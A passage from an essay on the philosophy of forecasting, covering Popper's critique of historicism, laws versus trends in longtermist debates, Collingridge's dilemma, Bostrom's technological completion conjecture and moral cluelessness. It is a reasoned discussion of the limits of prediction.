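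The argument depends mostly on the second step. Popper wrote that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he also argued that no predictor, human or otherwise, can scientifically predict its own future results. If a machine could calculate today what scientists will discover in 2050, they would have the discovery today. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagined a Stone Age man who predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the man describes its rim, spokes and hub, and realises that he has just invented it.

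Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition, because knowledge that someone has predicted no longer counts as future knowledge. Similarly, a professor could tell her students that they can't answer questions to which they don't know the answers, but this wouldn't prove that her exam contains any such questions. The objection is correct, but it makes little practical difference, because history is full of discoveries that nobody expected.

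A bigger problem for Popper is that people can predict a discovery without making it. Some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build it, and Wells did the same with the atomic bomb. The wheel is an unusual case because describing a wheel is most of the work of inventing it. People can also estimate the probability of a discovery, as Fermi did when he put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%.

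Popper accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under certain conditions. He ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it, and new knowledge affects some things much more than others. It could easily change how people generate electricity in 2070, but no discovery can raise the number of 70-year-olds that year above the number of 26-year-olds alive today. Richard McDonough similarly concludes that Popper refuted only certain "scientific" forms of historicism.

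### Laws and trends

Popper also explained why astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Scientific laws normally support only conditional predictions, so to predict an eclipse unconditionally, an astronomer must also know that the required conditions hold and will continue to hold. Astronomers can know this because empty space isolates the solar system and its motions repeat. Human societies, by contrast, affect one another and keep changing. In a 2020 *Philosophy of Physics Seminar* at Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, Sandberg gave similar reasons for astronomers' success: low complexity, little noise and strong theories.

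Unlike a law of physics, a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change, as the growth of British coal output did. Popper agreed that trends exist and can be useful to know about, but he thought we need to explain a trend before we can use it to explain or predict something else.

Masrani uses this distinction against longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future should be a main moral priority. He argues that climate scientists rely on laws, while people who forecast superintelligence only extend trends. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had argued that predicting climate change and predicting superintelligence differ only in degree, since forecasters can use laws and trends for both.

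The record of climate forecasts partly supports both of them. The physics proved much more accurate than the guesses about emissions, as Masrani would expect, but forecasts that combine the two have been useful. Knowing why a trend holds can also show that it must stop. For example, population growth sped up until the 1960s because death rates were falling, and death rates cannot fall forever.

Masrani goes too far when he calls it "completely nonsensical" to predict artificial general intelligence within 50 years. The prediction may be false, but people can give reasons for and against it. Masrani also cites Philip Tetlock's view that nobody can forecast world politics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and occasional lucky guesses. But in Tetlock's later study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead, specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did.

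His objection to very large numbers is stronger. In one scenario, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suppose that 10³⁴ digital beings live in the Milky Way each century for 10¹¹ centuries, which makes 10⁴⁵ lives. Masrani thinks this extends a trend without limit. Multiplying these figures is harmless as a description of one possible future, but the next step is to multiply the total by that future's probability, which nobody can check. Even a probability of one in 10²⁰ leaves 10²⁵ expected lives, over a thousand trillion times the number of people alive today. An untestable guess could then outweigh any amount of evidence about how to help people now.

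*Popper vs macrohistory* (Sandberg, 2021) argued that Popper's criticism goes too far and that large-scale history and the long-run future can be studied in a falsifiable way. Von Foerster's formula is a good example of a falsifiable claim, since it described two thousand years of population growth and later counts showed that the pattern had ended. Popper could reply that this shows only that people can test such patterns, and that this one failed. Hanson's sequence of growth modes has not failed, but it may take a century to test.

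Hindsight makes trends look more reliable than they are. In *Thinking Historically about the Future*, Gilman criticises the assumption that people can extrapolate the future because they can explain the past. Researchers can now give good reasons why birth rates fell, but to predict the fall, a forecaster in 1960 would have needed to know which causes would be strong enough to produce it.

### When nobody discovers anything new

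In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, which lists reasons why people fail to foresee the results of what they do. Two are ignorance and error, especially the habit of assuming that what happened before will happen again, as Malthus did with food and family size. People may also want an immediate result so much that they ignore later ones, or feel so bound by their values that they don't consider consequences at all. Merton's example was the Protestants whose hard work and thrift made them rich, which then weakened their thrift. More research can reduce ignorance, but it does little for people whose desires or values keep them from considering the consequences.

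Merton's last reason was that a public prediction can change what people do. Marx predicted that workers would become poorer. His followers spread the idea, and workers organised to bargain for better wages, which slowed the decline. The warning about ozone loss led governments to prevent it. A prediction can also help bring about what it describes, as Moore's law did when chip makers planned their products around it.

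In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can still be correct even though people react to it, if their reaction is known and changes smoothly with the forecast. Suppose that when a forecaster announces that *x*% of drivers will use a bridge, 80 − 0.6*x*% actually do, because some drivers avoid the expected queue. If she announces 70%, only 38% use it, but if she announces 50%, exactly 50% do. There may be no correct forecast when the answer is yes or no. For example, if a warning of disaster always leads to a ban that prevents it, and a reassuring forecast always leads to the disaster, neither forecast can come true.

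Forecasters also tend to study technologies one at a time, although the results may depend on the order in which they arrive. Bostrom expects biotechnology to make both new viruses and better vaccines possible. A world that gets the vaccines ten years before the viruses is much safer than one that gets the vaccines ten years after, even though both end up with the same capabilities. A surprise nuclear attack would have been more tempting if missile-carrying submarines had been developed later. Ten technologies can arrive in over 3.6 million orders. Most differences in order won't matter, but it is hard to know in advance which will.

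Finally, errors accumulate along the chain from a capability to a lasting consequence. If a forecast depends on six independent links, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is about 26%. If the links all depend on the same assumption, that chance could be as high as 80%, but an error in that assumption would ruin the whole forecast.

Errors in magnitude also multiply, as they did in Hansen's Scenario B, where forcing grew too fast and the model responded to it too strongly. If someone multiplies six estimates, each wrong by a factor of 1.5, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 11. If the errors are independent, some will usually cancel, so a factor of about 2.7 is more typical.

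### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but people can't yet see what harm it will do. By the time they can, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. He mentioned a British Royal Commission of the early 1900s that thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. The commissioners could not foresee the suburbs that would later make it hard to live without a car.

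Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies that are easy to correct if they turn out badly, because he did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. For example, a country that is unsure how much electricity it will need can build several small power stations, one at a time, and stop when it has enough. It could not do this with a single giant station that takes ten years to build. For similar reasons, Popper preferred what he called piecemeal social engineering, in which reformers pursue one specific goal at a time so that they can notice unwanted effects and correct them.

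The dilemma does not always apply. Arrhenius calculated the effect of carbon dioxide when people burned far less fuel than they do now, so ignorance can't fully explain why people came to depend on oil. Governments also managed to end CFC production after about half a century of use. The dilemma is worst when a technology spreads quickly but its harm takes decades to appear, as could happen if embryo editing became common before the first edited children grew old.

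### What people can still foresee

Bostrom conjectures that people will eventually attain every important capability that is possible, as long as research continues. If he is right, we can foresee roughly where research will end up. He calls this the Technological Completion Conjecture and compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where people pour the sand decides where it piles up first, but the whole box fills if they keep pouring.

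The conjecture could be false in two ways. First, some capability might be physically possible but too difficult ever to reach. A machine might be so complex, for instance, that engineers could neither build it by trial and error nor test its parts separately. Second, people might be able to develop a technology but never do so. Bostrom thinks that giving up technological development altogether would require worldwide agreement that lasted for tens of thousands of years. Preventing a single technology would be easier, but He Jiankui's gene-edited babies show how little it may take to break a prohibition. People might also stop doing research, in which case the conjecture would not apply.

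The conjecture gives no dates, which is a practical weakness. Human hibernation may never be developed, but its absence in any given year would not refute Bostrom. The conjecture also does not predict what people will do with their capabilities, which depends partly on values that may change.

To learn which capabilities are possible, forecasters can use what the engineer Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science. This means using known physical laws and computer simulations to study things that nobody can build yet. An early example is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on space travel. He worked out that, ignoring gravity and air resistance,

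gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel ÷ mass without fuel).

A satellite in low orbit travels at about 8 km a second. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at 4 km a second, the rocket must weigh about 7.4 times as much with fuel as without. Building such a rocket is difficult but not impossible, so it was reasonable to think, more than fifty years before a rocket reached orbit, that one could. Such calculations don't always settle what is feasible, and Bostrom notes that a good deal of this work on molecular manufacturing has not produced agreement. Sandberg has used the approach much more broadly in a book project called *Grand Futures*, which 80,000 Hours describes as a study of what living things might one day accomplish given the laws of physics.

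Physics also rules out some futures. *The End of Possibility* argues that present rates of exponential growth cannot last a million years in a finite universe. They could hardly last even ten thousand. An economy growing at 2% a year becomes 10⁸⁰ times larger in about 9,300 years, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support as much output as the whole world economy produces now. These limits are not certain, because physicists might someday revise the laws behind them, but they are much safer to rely on than most trends.

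Bostrom similarly argues that the longer the period, the less likely people are to remain in anything like the present human condition throughout it. They could leave it by dying out or by becoming "posthuman", for example by living far longer than people do now. If the chance of leaving this condition were 1% each century, the chance of still being in it would be 37% after ten thousand years and 0.004% after a hundred thousand.

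This argument works only if the chance of change doesn't fall too quickly. If the chance is 1% in the first century and halves every century after that, there is about a 98% chance that the condition lasts forever. Bostrom suggests that a very stable political system with powerful surveillance might keep things as they are for a very long time. The argument also doesn't show which change will come, such as whether people will die out or learn to live for a thousand years.

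### Preparing without accurate predictions

In *Nanotechnology and Societal Transformation*, Crow and Sarewitz focus more on how a society copes with change than on foreseeing it. They point out that the Luddites smashed power looms because they opposed losing their jobs, not technology as such. People want more control over the future and a stable present, which new technology keeps disrupting. Crow and Sarewitz think people can prepare for such disruption without accurate prediction, but Bostrom replies that learning and resilience themselves depend on it.

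Crow and Sarewitz themselves rely on some prediction. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology and Societal Transformation* quotes their conclusion that if nanotechnology delivers even a small proportion of the expected advances, the effects on society will be "far-reaching and profound". This conditional prediction is their reason for preparing, so the disagreement is about how much people need to predict in order to prepare.

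A fire brigade, for example, needs to know roughly how many fires to expect, not which house will burn next. But general readiness would not have led governments to restrict refrigerants to protect the ozone layer. For that, they needed a specific prediction from chemists. Bostrom agrees that flexible plans and quick reactions are often sensible, but he thinks there may be traps that people can avoid only if they foresee them. Crow and Sarewitz's approach suits harms that are small enough to recover from and frequent enough to learn from, but after a nuclear war there might be few people left to apply what was learned.

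### Does ignorance of the future leave any basis for choice?

Some philosophers think that ignorance of the future threatens ordinary moral decisions too. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit who raids a village in what is now southern Germany, about a century before Christ, and spares a pregnant woman. The bandit could not have known that she would be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Many less dramatic acts also affect who is born in later generations, so the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total. Lenman concluded that people cannot decide what is right by trying to bring about the best overall consequences.

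The obvious reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. Sparing the woman might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but killing her might prevent the birth of someone who would have stopped one. If the bandit has no reason to think either more likely, he can ignore both and consider only the woman in front of him. Lenman doubted that ignorance justifies treating such possibilities as equally likely. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves defended the reply for cases like this, which she called simple cluelessness.

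She was more worried about what she called complex cluelessness, where people have reasons to expect large effects in both directions but can't weigh them. Bed nets protect children from malaria, but they may also change population size, which could affect economic growth, war and the risk of extinction. Suppose the nets do 1 unit of good now, and later do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. If the chance of later good is 51%, the expected total is +3. If it is 49%, the total is −1. The decision depends on a difference of two percentage points that nobody knows how to estimate.

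Masrani dismisses complex cluelessness as "not being able to see into the future". This is a fair response to worries about a child's remote descendants, but not to worries about population growth, which could do good or harm in known ways. Greaves's preferred way out is to work on reducing the risk of human extinction, because the long-run value of that work seems clearer. Masrani calls this reasoning circular. It isn't quite, because extinction would end the human future, and someone who expects that future to be good has a reason to prevent it. But we can know that extinction would be bad without knowing how to make it less likely. People who agree that nuclear war would be horrific still disagree about whether a larger arsenal would deter it or provoke it.

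The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that the problem is severe. He considered a rule that permits any option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every reasonable assignment of probabilities. Under this rule, someone who cares about all long-run effects may have no reason to prefer a charity that distributes malaria nets to one that grants wishes to sick children. Better evidence about how many lives the nets save would not help, because the uncertainty comes from what happens afterwards.

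Thorstad and Mogensen argued in *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020) that it can be rational to decide by simple rules that ignore distant effects, because trying to calculate those effects takes time and the result may be no more accurate than a guess. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Sylvester Kollin and colleagues went further and proposed setting aside the consequences we are clueless about and choosing based on the rest. A donor could then buy the nets because they save children from malaria. A critic can object that the effects the donor sets aside may be far larger than the ones she counts. The donor could accept this and still buy the nets, since the critic can't tell her whether those effects favor buying them or not.
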